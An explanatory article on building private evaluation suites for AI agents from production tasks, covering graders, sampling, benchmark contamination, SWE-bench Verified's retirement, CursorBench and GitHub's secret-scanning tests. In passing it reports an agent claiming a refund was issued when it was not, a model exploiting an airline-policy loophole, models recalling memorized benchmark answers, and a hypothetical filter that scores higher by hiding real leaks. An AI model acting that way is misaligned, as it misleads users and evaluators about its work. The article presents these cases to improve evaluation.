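# Private evaluation suites for language models: building them from production tasks and calibrating them against real usage

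## What is a private evaluation suite, and why are public benchmarks not enough?

A private evaluation suite is a set of test tasks that an organisation draws from its own work and keeps to itself, so that it can measure how well a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) does that work. Teams mainly use the suite to decide whether a newly released model (the candidate) would improve their product if it replaced the one they use now (the incumbent). They face this decision often. In a single week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models, as Marie noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026).

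Most teams shipping AI agents can't tell whether a new model helps their product, according to Anthropic's *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), which announces a training session for companies that build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave no figures and was promoting the session, but its reason is plausible. An agent is a model that works in several steps and uses tools to do things like look up an order or edit a file, and it can go wrong in a different way at each step before the customer sees anything.

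### The parts of a suite

An annoyed customer might ask an online shop's support agent for a refund on a faulty kettle. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, works through a similar refund.

A task is one test case. It has a fixed input (the customer's message), a starting environment (a copy of the shop's database with the kettle order in it) and criteria for success. An attempt is one run of the model on that task. The same model can issue the refund on one attempt and get it wrong on the next, so teams run several attempts and report either pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, or a stricter figure such as pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

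A grader scores the attempt. It can be code, a person or another language model, which is then called a judge. Anthropic's refund task uses several graders. Code checks the database to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without having issued one. Other code searches the record of the attempt for required actions, including an identity check and a refund of no more than 100, and enforces a limit of ten turns. A judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and followed the refund policy it had looked up.

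The harness is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, limits and the loop that runs them. Changing the harness can change the score even if the model stays the same, so a result always reflects both. The shop's evaluation suite would consist of the kettle refund and a few dozen cancellations, complaints and escalations, each with its graders.

All of this is offline evaluation, which needs no live users. GitHub, in describing how it chooses models for its Copilot coding assistant, defines offline evaluations as tests it runs before any change to production. Online evaluation measures outcomes among real users, for example in an A/B test, where randomly chosen customers get the candidate and the rest keep the incumbent. An offline run is quick, and no customer is harmed by a bad refund decision, but it can create false confidence if the tasks don't resemble what customers ask.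 An A/B test measures what people do, but it needs enough traffic, and Anthropic says it takes days or weeks.

Some teams therefore use offline and online tests for different purposes. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the evaluator of a code-completion model called Mellum used offline tests to reject bad configurations and online tests to choose among the rest. *Worth Accepting* describes this division as the most important strategic decision in the process. Cursor, the company behind a widely used AI coding tool, took a similar view when it built a system for routing requests between models. It used offline analysis to remove weak options, but still considered live developer traffic "the most representative test".

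### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic recommends separate collections of tasks for capability and regression suites. A capability suite measures what the agent can do well, and should start with a low pass rate because it contains tasks the agent struggles with. For the shop, one such task might be a refund on an order that the customer paid for partly with a gift card and partly with a credit card that has since expired. A regression suite checks that the agent still does everything it used to do. It should include the plain kettle refund, and its pass rate should be near 100%.

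Suppose the candidate raises the shop's capability score from 25% to 60% while its regression score falls from 99% to 93%. It handles awkward refunds far better but fails more often on ordinary ones, which probably make up most of the queue. Averaging the two scores would hide the decline on ordinary refunds.

Once an agent reliably passes a capability task, the task can "graduate" into the regression suite. If such tasks stay in the capability suite until the current model passes all of it, the suite can no longer show that a new model is better. Qodo, a code-review startup, had a similar problem. It was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 because its one-shot tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. It then built a new set of tests. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the model looking good, but one-shot tests could miss the same kind of gains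 in any company's model.

### How teams came to build them

Few teams begin with a suite. According to Anthropic, manual testing and intuition work surprisingly well at first. Problems start after launch, when users report that the agent feels worse since the last change and the team can only guess whether it is. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow matters such as concision and file edits, and later for harder-to-define faults such as over-engineering.

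Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its tests around three demands that a user might make of an editing agent: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first. Automated judges now do most of the grading, using criteria that the product team wrote, and people still check the judges from time to time. Descript now runs separate suites for quality and regressions. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a 2026 conference talk by Zhu and Arasanipalai, reported that a suite built from real user projects gives the company figures on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours for each model change.

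Bolt, whose agent builds apps, started later, when it already had many users. Within three months it had a system that runs the agent, inspects the code automatically, sends other agents to click through the finished apps in a browser, and uses judges for questions such as whether the agent followed instructions. Both cases show that a product team can build a suite in months, but neither company has published a comparison of its decisions before and after, so it is unclear how much they improved.

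### Why public scores track usefulness only loosely

It is cheaper to read the scores that model developers publish on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks that outsiders can run. The most closely studied is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, each based on a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes the hidden tests that the original code failed, without breaking those that it passed.

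Anthropic's marketing profile *Working at the frontier* recounts that Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt and his colleagues noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. They built a private suite, CursorBench, from real coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives four reasons for the mismatch.

The tasks in public benchmarks differ from production work. SWE-bench and its variants consist mostly of isolated bug fixes. Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of task, but many are puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that aren't part of a software engineer's job.

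Public benchmark prompts also spell out too much. The median task description in CursorBench is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. One CursorBench task is an error trace with the single word "fix". Developers who write like that leave the model to work out what they want, and often several designs would satisfy them. A benchmark with fixed tests must either reject some of those designs or describe the wanted one so fully that the model has nothing left to interpret. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reached the same conclusion. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark with task descriptions a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

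Public benchmarks also usually grade only whether the code works, while developers care about its readability, how long they waited, what it cost and how the agent behaved. Stricter criteria can reveal differences between models that had similar scores. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades design and thoroughness as well as correctness. Six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version scored between 23.9% and 45.5% on this one. The tasks were also larger, so the wider spread can't be attributed to grading alone.

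Cursor's remaining reason is that models may have been trained on the answers, since public benchmarks come from open-source code and developers train models on that code. Cursor adds that a fixed, narrow set of tasks produces scores that are close together. Its example compares two 2025 models on SWE-bench Verified. Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model, scored 73.3%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 74.9%. That is a difference of about eight problems in 500, which chance could easily produce. A team choosing between them on these scores would have taken the cheaper model and expected no loss in performance. The example is slightly weaker than Cursor suggests, because its evidence that the two models really differ is their results on Terminal-Bench, which is also a public benchmark.

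### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Cursor and Cognition both sell coding agents and promote their own benchmarks. OpenAI's criticism carries more weight because it concerns a benchmark OpenAI itself released, SWE-bench Verified. The company released it in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept the 500 that seemed sound. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the score.

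The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description never gave. For example, code could pass one problem from the project pylint only if it contained a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

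OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that did exactly what the descriptions asked would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the leading models were already at 81%.

Some models could also draw on memory of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, for up to 15 turns per problem, to find out what they had memorized. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task for some problems. Gemini needed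 only the problem's identifier. The probe shows that leaks happened but doesn't measure how many points they added to the models' scores.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* sets out a way to estimate that number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has an evaluator write unreleased tasks that match the public ones in difficulty, run the same model on both sets under the same conditions, and subtract:

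inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched private tasks

A model that scores 78% on the public set and 70% on the matched set has a gap of eight points. This gap includes every effect of public exposure, so it can't show how much comes from training on the answers. A 2024 study of 20 models on a question-answering benchmark found gaps as large as 16 points, but that result doesn't show how large the gap would be for coding.

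OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name another benchmark in its place.

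### What public benchmarks are still good for

The best argument for public benchmarks is that outsiders could establish most of this for themselves. Anyone can read the tasks, rerun them and report problems. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems on its own infrastructure, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) points out that public datasets also allow fair comparison between models and reproducible research, though it acknowledges the risk of leaks.

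Public benchmarks are also cheap. Others have written the tasks and usually paid for the runs, whereas a private suite costs money to build and more to maintain. A team choosing among thirty models cannot test them all properly, but it can use public scores to cut the list to three or four. Low scores are more useful for this than high ones. Leaked answers can raise a weak model's score, so a high score may mean little, but a model that trails by 30 points on a test whose answers have circulated for years is unlikely to be the one the team is looking for.

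Even that screen needs scores produced under similar conditions. Marie complained that developers often publish launch-day results with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools they used. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for agentic coding if the scores from that September week were taken at face value, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But on CursorBench 4.1, Cursor lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 41.9% on its highest effort setting and Fable 5.2, a slightly later Anthropic model, at 53.4% on its lowest.

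### What outsiders cannot check

A reader has to take those CursorBench figures on trust. Epoch AI can rerun SWE-bench Verified, but for CursorBench it copies the results that Cursor publishes. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of Arabic-language benchmarks, says that private benchmarks make verification impossible. It recommends hidden test sets and regular refreshes as other ways to stop leaks. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that closed benchmarks also don't stop a company from trying many versions in private and publishing the flattering one.

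This hardly matters for a shop that tests refunds to choose its own model, because the people reading the score own the tasks and can open any attempt that looks odd. But the shop doesn't have outsiders checking its tasks for free, as a public benchmark does, and OpenAI's two audits suggest that many broken tasks can remain even after expert review.

The objection has force when a company uses a private score to advertise a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for the model's predecessor, and disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents. Anthropic and Cursor have also announced models with scores from internal tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), Ganhotra collects these cases and asks for every score, public or private, to come with an audit trail showing what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated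 requirements in the tests, what the developer did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Cursor partly meets this standard. It publishes costs beside scores, logs changes to the tasks, and warns that small differences may not be meaningful. But it also trains its own Composer models in the same harness that its users work in, and nobody outside the company can test whether that gives those models an advantage on CursorBench.

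## How do real user requests become test tasks?

A production log records what a customer wrote and what the agent did. It usually doesn't include the files and data as they stood when the request came in, or a definition of a good result, so a team has to add both to turn an entry into a task. The team also has to decide which of its thousands of entries are worth that work.

### Permission and personal data

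The team first needs the right to reuse the request. The customer who complained about her faulty kettle probably didn't expect the shop to keep her message for years and send it to several AI companies. European data-protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for, and business customers often set stricter limits in their contracts. Testing a candidate model often means sending the text to a new provider, which an agreement covering the current model's provider may not allow.

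Blanking out personal details can break the task. If the kettle customer's name and order number are removed, the agent can't perform the identity check the task is meant to test. The team should instead invent a name, address and order number and use them consistently in the message, the database and any attached emails. It should leave the spelling mistakes and irritation in, since a tidied message is easier to understand than the one the customer sent. Automatic filters catch card numbers and most names but can miss a remark like "I'm the only vet in the village", so a person should read every task before it enters the suite. Coding logs need the same check for passwords and access keys.

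Cursor avoids much of this by using its own engineers' coding sessions. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends invented examples and open datasets when production data is "limited, sensitive, or unavailable", but only as a supplement to realistic data.

### Choosing which requests to use

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month. The simplest method is uniform sampling, in which the team draws 200 requests at random and every request has the same chance of being picked. If the incumbent fails 8 of the 200, its failure rate in production is probably near 4%, provided the tasks reproduce the original conditions and the graders are right.

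Most of those 200 requests will be routine, and any decent model will pass them. A type of request that makes up 1% of traffic will appear twice on average and has a 13% chance of not appearing at all (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). The team also has to decide whether to sample messages or customers. If it samples messages, a customer who wrote thirty times has thirty chances of being selected. Sampling customers gives each person one chance, which is better for finding out how many people had a bad experience.

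To learn about rare requests, the team can group the log by type of work and sample each group separately. Statisticians call the groups strata. People or a language model can label a few thousand requests by what the customer wanted, which also shows how common each type is. The shop might then take 50 tasks from each of three groups, with these results for the candidate:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Tasks | Pass rate |
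|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 80% | 50 | 96% |
| Cancellation | 15% | 50 | 90% |
| Disputed refund | 5% | 50 | 60% |

The candidate passed 123 of the 150 tasks, or 82%. That figure describes the suite, in which disputed refunds are far more common than in the shop's real queue. To estimate the pass rate in production, the team multiplies each group's pass rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

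0.80 × 96% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.3%

Sampling by stratum lets a team estimate both the overall rate and the rate for each type of request, as long as the traffic shares are right and the team samples randomly within each type.

The separate rates can matter more than the total. In *Why Custom Evals Matter for Production LLMs*, Olson describes an app that teaches young children to pronounce letters and sounds. The team labelled more than 500 recordings from real classrooms, with background noise and children talking over each other. When OpenAI released a new audio model, it did better than the old one on some sounds and worse on others, and the team decided that the overall gain didn't justify switching. The recordings also showed that noise-reducing microphones were filtering out sounds like /k/ and /p/. Better headsets fixed this without a change of model. Olson, whose company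 sells evaluation tools, gives no scores, so the size of the differences is unknown.

### What a collection of failures can show

Anthropic advises new teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams can find these failures in the bug tracker and the support queue, and should begin with the ones that affect users most. Changes made early in a product's life tend to have large effects, so a few dozen tasks are enough to detect them. These tasks are good for checking whether a known fault is gone.

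Tasks built only from failures can't show how often the product fails. Suppose the incumbent model fails 400 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, or 4%. The team turns 50 of those failures into tasks, and the candidate model passes 60% of them. If that rate holds for all 400, the candidate would still fail 160. But the suite contains none of the 9,600 requests that the incumbent handled correctly, so the candidate scores 60% no matter how many of those it fails. If it fails 1% of them, it fails 256 requests in total, or 2.6%. If it fails 3%, it fails 448 in total, or 4.5%, which is worse than the incumbent.

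The failures that reach a bug tracker aren't typical of all failures. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A customer will complain about a missing refund but may never notice a slightly wrong delivery date.

Chance also distorts the comparison. Suppose the incumbent fails a request three times in ten. If the team adds the request to the suite because of one of those failures, the incumbent will pass it seven times in ten when the team runs it again. A team that compares the candidate's new attempts with the incumbent's recorded failures would therefore see an improvement even if the two models were identical. To avoid this, the team has to run both models afresh.

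### Removing duplicates

When a courier loses a van, forty customers may ask the same question. Turning all forty requests into tasks would cost forty times as much to run as using one and add little information, because a model that fails one will probably fail most of the others. Software can find likely duplicates by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for lists that are close together. A person should check the matches, because similar requests can need different answers. For example, a customer who asks for a refund on a kettle may be entitled to one ten days after delivery but not after a hundred.

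The team should record how many duplicate requests it removed, or a very common question will count the same as a rare one. It should also compare the tasks with the examples in the agent's prompt. If the prompt contains the kettle refund and its correct answer, the task tests little more than whether the agent can copy that answer.

### Restoring the files and data

The correct answer to the kettle request depends on the earlier messages in the conversation, the order record before anyone changed it, the refund policy in force that day, and the date. If the team reruns the task six months later without resetting the clock, the order may fall outside the return period, which would change the correct answer from a refund to a refusal.

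For a coding request, the team returns the project to its state before the developer's change and installs the same versions of the tools. It also removes the project's later history, because an agent could look up the answer there. If the agent consulted a live service, the team must include a recorded copy of what that service returned.

Some requests can't be restored because nobody saved the data they relied on. If the team drops them all, the suite will lean towards self-contained questions, which are often easier. A better solution is to save snapshots of a small random share of live requests from now on, though the snapshots need the same privacy checks as the messages.

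### Success criteria, reference solutions and a second expert

The people who know the users best should help to define success. Anthropic encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks. Contributors should describe the result the user needed, because using the current model's old reply as the standard would penalise a new model that found something better.

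Even careful task writers can fail to foresee a good answer. In τ2-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. The airline might disagree, and someone at the company has to decide whether such solutions are acceptable before the score is of much use.

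The description should also make clear everything the graders check. Anthropic notes that some tasks in Terminal-Bench could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in one particular place. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some of its own tasks asked agents to reach a stated score but the graders required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it.

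A reference solution, meaning a known working answer that passes every grader, catches many of these faults. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. For the kettle task, it would be a completed identity check, a refund of the right amount, a closed ticket and a suitable reply. The team can also run the graders on the untouched starting state to make sure that it fails. If a strong model passes none of a hundred attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model.

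Finally, two experts in the subject should be able to judge an attempt separately and reach the same verdict. Anthropic adds that they should be able to pass the task themselves. At the shop, two experienced support workers might read the same five attempts at the kettle refund. If one accepts an offer of store credit and the other rejects it, they should add a rule about store credit to the task and judge the attempts again.

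Dropping every task on which the experts keep disagreeing would probably leave the suite with too few vague requests to represent real usage. Vague requests probably cause many of the disagreements, and real users send a lot of them.

### Cases where the agent should hold back

Anthropic learned about unbalanced suites when it built web search into its Claude app. The model needed to search for the weather, but not for the name of Apple's founder, which it already knew. If a suite contains only questions that need a search, a model that searches for everything gets full marks. Anthropic therefore wrote tasks of both kinds, and still had to revise the prompts and the tests many times to find a good balance.

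If a test set has 50 questions that need a search and 50 that don't, a model that always searches scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, while a model that never searches scores the reverse. Both average 50%, so the team should report the two halves separately. An even split also won't match real traffic, so if the team wants to estimate a production rate, it needs to weight each half by its share of that traffic, as with the shop's three groups.

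Most agents have some action that should be tested both in cases that call for it and in cases that don't. A shop's refund tests, for example, need customers who aren't entitled to a refund as well as customers who are. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a separate set of Cursor tests for questions that the agent should answer without editing code. In one CursorBench task, the prompt blames the wrong part of the program. According to Anthropic, this task shows whether the model challenges the user's assumption or pursues it fruitlessly.

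### How Cursor built CursorBench

Cursor already had a tool, Cursor Blame, that could connect requests with finished work. According to Cursor's documentation, it analyses committed code (code that a developer has saved into a project's history) and identifies which lines came from AI, which model wrote them and which conversation produced them. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) describes how Cursor uses the tool to trace committed code back to the original request, which then becomes the basis of a task.

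*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* summarises a more manual version of the process, described by Cursor researcher Sasha Rush. Engineers recorded the questions they asked a model and the code changes they then submitted as a result, and the team cleaned up the pairs. In either version, the submitted change can serve as a reference solution that a working engineer considered good enough to submit.

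Tracing backwards from committed code misses requests where the developer threw away everything the agent wrote and gave up, because there is no commit to trace. Requests that ended badly may therefore be less common in the suite than in real use, unless Cursor adds them some other way.

The resulting CursorBench tasks are much larger than those in public benchmarks. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. In 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the solution changes only one or two lines. Yet CursorBench's prompts are much shorter than those in the public benchmarks. Heloir Yan argues that a long description with a short solution mainly tests whether a model can follow instructions, while CursorBench tests whether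 it can work out what the user wants.

Line counts are a crude measure of difficulty, though, since renaming a variable in fifty files changes many lines but is easy. One published CursorBench task is hard because the fault is in an unexpected place. In it, a developer complains that a program reported "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts had succeeded. The prompt points to about 35 lines of code and to logs from the live system, and the agent has to find and fix the bug.

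The logs contain unrelated warnings that could mislead the agent. The cause is esbuild 0.20.2, a tool that translates the developers' code into an older form of JavaScript. It mistranslates one kind of declaration, so the program stores the error from the first attempt and never clears it. Even when a later attempt succeeds, the program raises the old error.

This task wouldn't work without careful restoration, because an agent without the logs would lack part of the evidence, and a newer version of esbuild might not have the bug. It also shows that a task with a vague prompt can still meet Anthropic's demand for clear criteria. The developer doesn't say what is wrong, but two engineers who know the cause could easily agree on whether an agent found and fixed it. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether an agent had met a request to "clean up" the same file.

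### How its ranking compares with public ones

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists scores for ten models from early 2026 or earlier. Cursor develops the Composer models and made Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
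| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 52.1 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |

These scores come from Cursor's own harness, except the Terminal-Bench scores for the two Opus models, which come from a public leaderboard where the models ran in Claude Code.

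The three benchmarks rank these ten models more similarly than Cursor's criticism of public benchmarks might suggest. CursorBench has a rank correlation of 0.87 with SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.88 with Terminal-Bench, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Any of the three could have separated the strongest models from the weakest.

The choice of benchmark matters more when a team is deciding between two particular models. GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.5 by 8.1 points on CursorBench and by 8.4 on Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark. But it trails by 5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is also public, so a team relying on that benchmark would have chosen Opus 4.5 instead.

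All three Composer models also rank higher on CursorBench than on either public benchmark. Composer 2 is second on CursorBench, fifth on SWE-bench Multilingual and third on Terminal-Bench. Its training raised its score over Kimi K2.5's by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 14.4 on Terminal-Bench. Cursor deliberately trained it on problems that resemble real sessions, so it may have acquired skills that the public tests hardly measure. It may also have adapted to features of Cursor's harness and codebase that matter little elsewhere.

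### Agreement with what users do

Cursor's main evidence for its suite, CursorBench, comes from live users. In March 2026, Cursor published a post about its methods, which it summarised as a "hybrid online-offline eval process". Heloir Yan reports that one chart in the post shows that CursorBench rankings agree more closely with Cursor's online measures than public benchmark rankings do. Yan considers this chart the most important in the post because maintainers of public benchmarks usually have no product or users to check their scores against.

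Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures that Cursor uses online. The "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, and one who pastes in an error message probably wasn't. Heule and Katz use these measures in A/B tests of different harnesses. They acknowledge that even the best benchmarks only approximate real usage.

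The agreement is encouraging for Cursor's purposes, but its strength is hard to judge. Neither Heloir Yan nor *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* gives a correlation coefficient, and the latter notes that the case rests mostly on Cursor's own system. It would also help to know how each user's model was chosen. If users chose for themselves, people with harder problems may have picked stronger models, which would make those models look worse online than they are.

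### Criticisms of CursorBench

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* traces CursorBench tasks to sessions of Cursor's own engineering team. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* describes the source as production Cursor sessions, which could suggest that the tasks come from customers. Cursor's engineers build an AI coding tool, know how to prompt one and work mostly in their own company's code, so their problems may be quite different from those of a bank maintaining a thirty-year-old payment system.

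Cursor relies on private code to keep the answers out of training data. The report's description of the benchmark as "completely avoiding train-set contamination" was too strong. Cursor later disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data of Grok 4.5, a SpaceXAI model. It acknowledged that this gave Grok an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench, and removed the data for future models. Cursor deserves credit for the disclosure, but outsiders could not have discovered the leak by examining the benchmark, and a company that trains models on its own code can easily repeat the mistake.

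Cursor also doesn't publish the number of tasks. Composer 2 leads Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points, which would be about three tasks out of 100 or 31 out of 1,000. A three-task lead could easily be luck. Cursor averages several runs, which reduces the effect of chance within each task but can't make up for having few tasks. Its leaderboard warns readers about small differences but gives them no way to tell which differences are small.

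The most obvious objection is Cursor's commercial position. Anthropic called Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because Cursor offers every major model alongside its own. That neutrality has been harder to claim since 14 August, when Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. Cursor now promotes Grok 4.7, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, partly by citing the model's CursorBench score. Digital Applied (2026) argues that a vendor that controls the task mix, run limits and harness can't offer the independence of a public benchmark.

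*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks, but ahead of both on CursorBench when all the models used Cursor's default settings. A home advantage would produce this pattern, but so would a model that is better suited to Cursor. On the current leaderboard, however, Cursor places Grok 4.7's best result 22nd of 53 entries, at 48.6%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4%. If Cursor were rigging the benchmark, it would presumably have placed Grok higher. A subtler bias could still add a few points, which is enough to reverse the order of many entries between first and 22nd place.

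### GitHub's secret-scanning test

GitHub evaluated models for secret scanning, which looks for passwords and access keys that developers have accidentally left in their code. The existing scanner raised many false alarms, and GitHub wanted a model to filter them out. Each input is a suspicious piece of text with some surrounding code, and the model only has to decide whether the text is a real credential. A team can assemble thousands of such cases far more easily than it can restore a coding session, but the hard part is determining the correct answer for each one.

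GitHub first decided which mistakes it could accept. An unnecessary alert wastes a developer's time, but suppressing a real one may leave a working password exposed. GitHub therefore aimed to raise precision (the share of alerts that concern real credentials) while keeping recall (the share of real credentials that still trigger an alert) above a fixed minimum.

Suppose the scanner raises 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are real, so precision is 20%. A filter that removes 95% of the 800 false alarms and keeps 196 of the real alerts leaves 236 alerts. Precision rises to 83%, and recall is 98%.

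That calculation depends on knowing which alerts are real, and the production records don't reliably show it. A developer may close an alert because it was wrong, because she has replaced the exposed password, because she has accepted the risk, or because she needs to clear it to continue working. GitHub warns that these cases can look alike in the data.

Suppose the team counts every closed alert as a false alarm, but 80 of the 800 were real credentials that developers had since replaced. A perfect filter would keep those 80 and appear to remove only 90% of the false alarms. A model could reach 95% only by hiding at least 40 real leaks, and it would then score higher than the perfect filter. GitHub treated the records as clues and had people review important or ambiguous groups. It also suggests using a language model to pick out the doubtful cases for them.

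GitHub also kept the surrounding code in its test cases, because that code can mislead a model. In a simplified example, the scanner has flagged the contents of a variable called `candidate_value`, but a nearby variable called `example_token` sounds more like a secret. A model may write a convincing explanation about the wrong variable, and a test set that contained only the flagged text would not reveal this mistake. GitHub then wrote artificial cases to cover situations that were rare in its data, including placeholders, test code and missing context.

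On the finished offline dataset, GitHub's system produced 95% fewer false positives while recall stayed within the limit. GitHub doesn't publish the size of the dataset, the limit or the final recall, so other companies can't tell how many real credentials the filter would miss. GitHub took the result as a reason to start an online experiment, not as proof of how the system would behave in production.

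## How are answers graded, and how far can the grader be trusted?

A model's score is a count of its graders' verdicts, so bad grading can make a team choose the wrong model even when the tasks are good. Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with a language model where code won't work, and with people sparingly, mainly to check the other two.

Grading code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can't detect rudeness, and it rejects correct answers in a form its writer didn't expect. A language model judge can handle varied wording, but it costs more than code and may give a different verdict on the same reply the second time. Experts set the standard for both, but they are slow. A support worker who takes three minutes to grade a conversation would need 50 hours to grade 1,000.

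Most tasks need more than one kind of grader. For an agent that writes research reports, Anthropic suggests exact matching for questions with one right answer, such as a company's quarterly revenue, and a judge to look for unsupported claims and missing facts. The team then decides whether an attempt must pass every grader or only reach a threshold on the weighted total of their scores.

### Grading the final state or the steps

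Anthropic usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. In the kettle example, this means checking the refund and the ticket, and checking that nothing else in the database has changed. Engineers often want to test whether the agent used certain tools in a certain order, but Anthropic found that such tests fail good work because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody foresaw.

Some steps matter even when the final state is right. An agent that refunds the kettle without an identity check reaches the right final state only because the customer happened to be genuine, and the shop should fail that attempt. The grader needs to confirm that the identity check came before the refund. The grade shouldn't depend on whether the agent read the refund policy before or after it looked up the order.

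Cognition uses two less common code graders in its FrontierCode benchmark. One runs the tests that the agent wrote on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. The other uses a language model to adapt the reference tests to the names the agent chose, then runs them as ordinary code. This would help with problems like the one in SWE-bench Verified that a solution could pass only if it named a function `get_annotation`, although the model can make mistakes when it edits the tests.

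### Rubrics, partial credit and "unknown"

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good reply, such as "states the refund amount" or "promises nothing that the refund policy doesn't allow". Without one, a judge asked "Was this a good reply?" has to decide what "good" means. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality. A single judge might rate a charming reply as more accurate than it is.

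Cognition divides its criteria into blockers, which a solution must satisfy to score anything, and weighted criteria, which add to the score. In one task, the model had to send every warning through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere other than the rest. The task's blockers ruled out this approach, so the solution scored zero.

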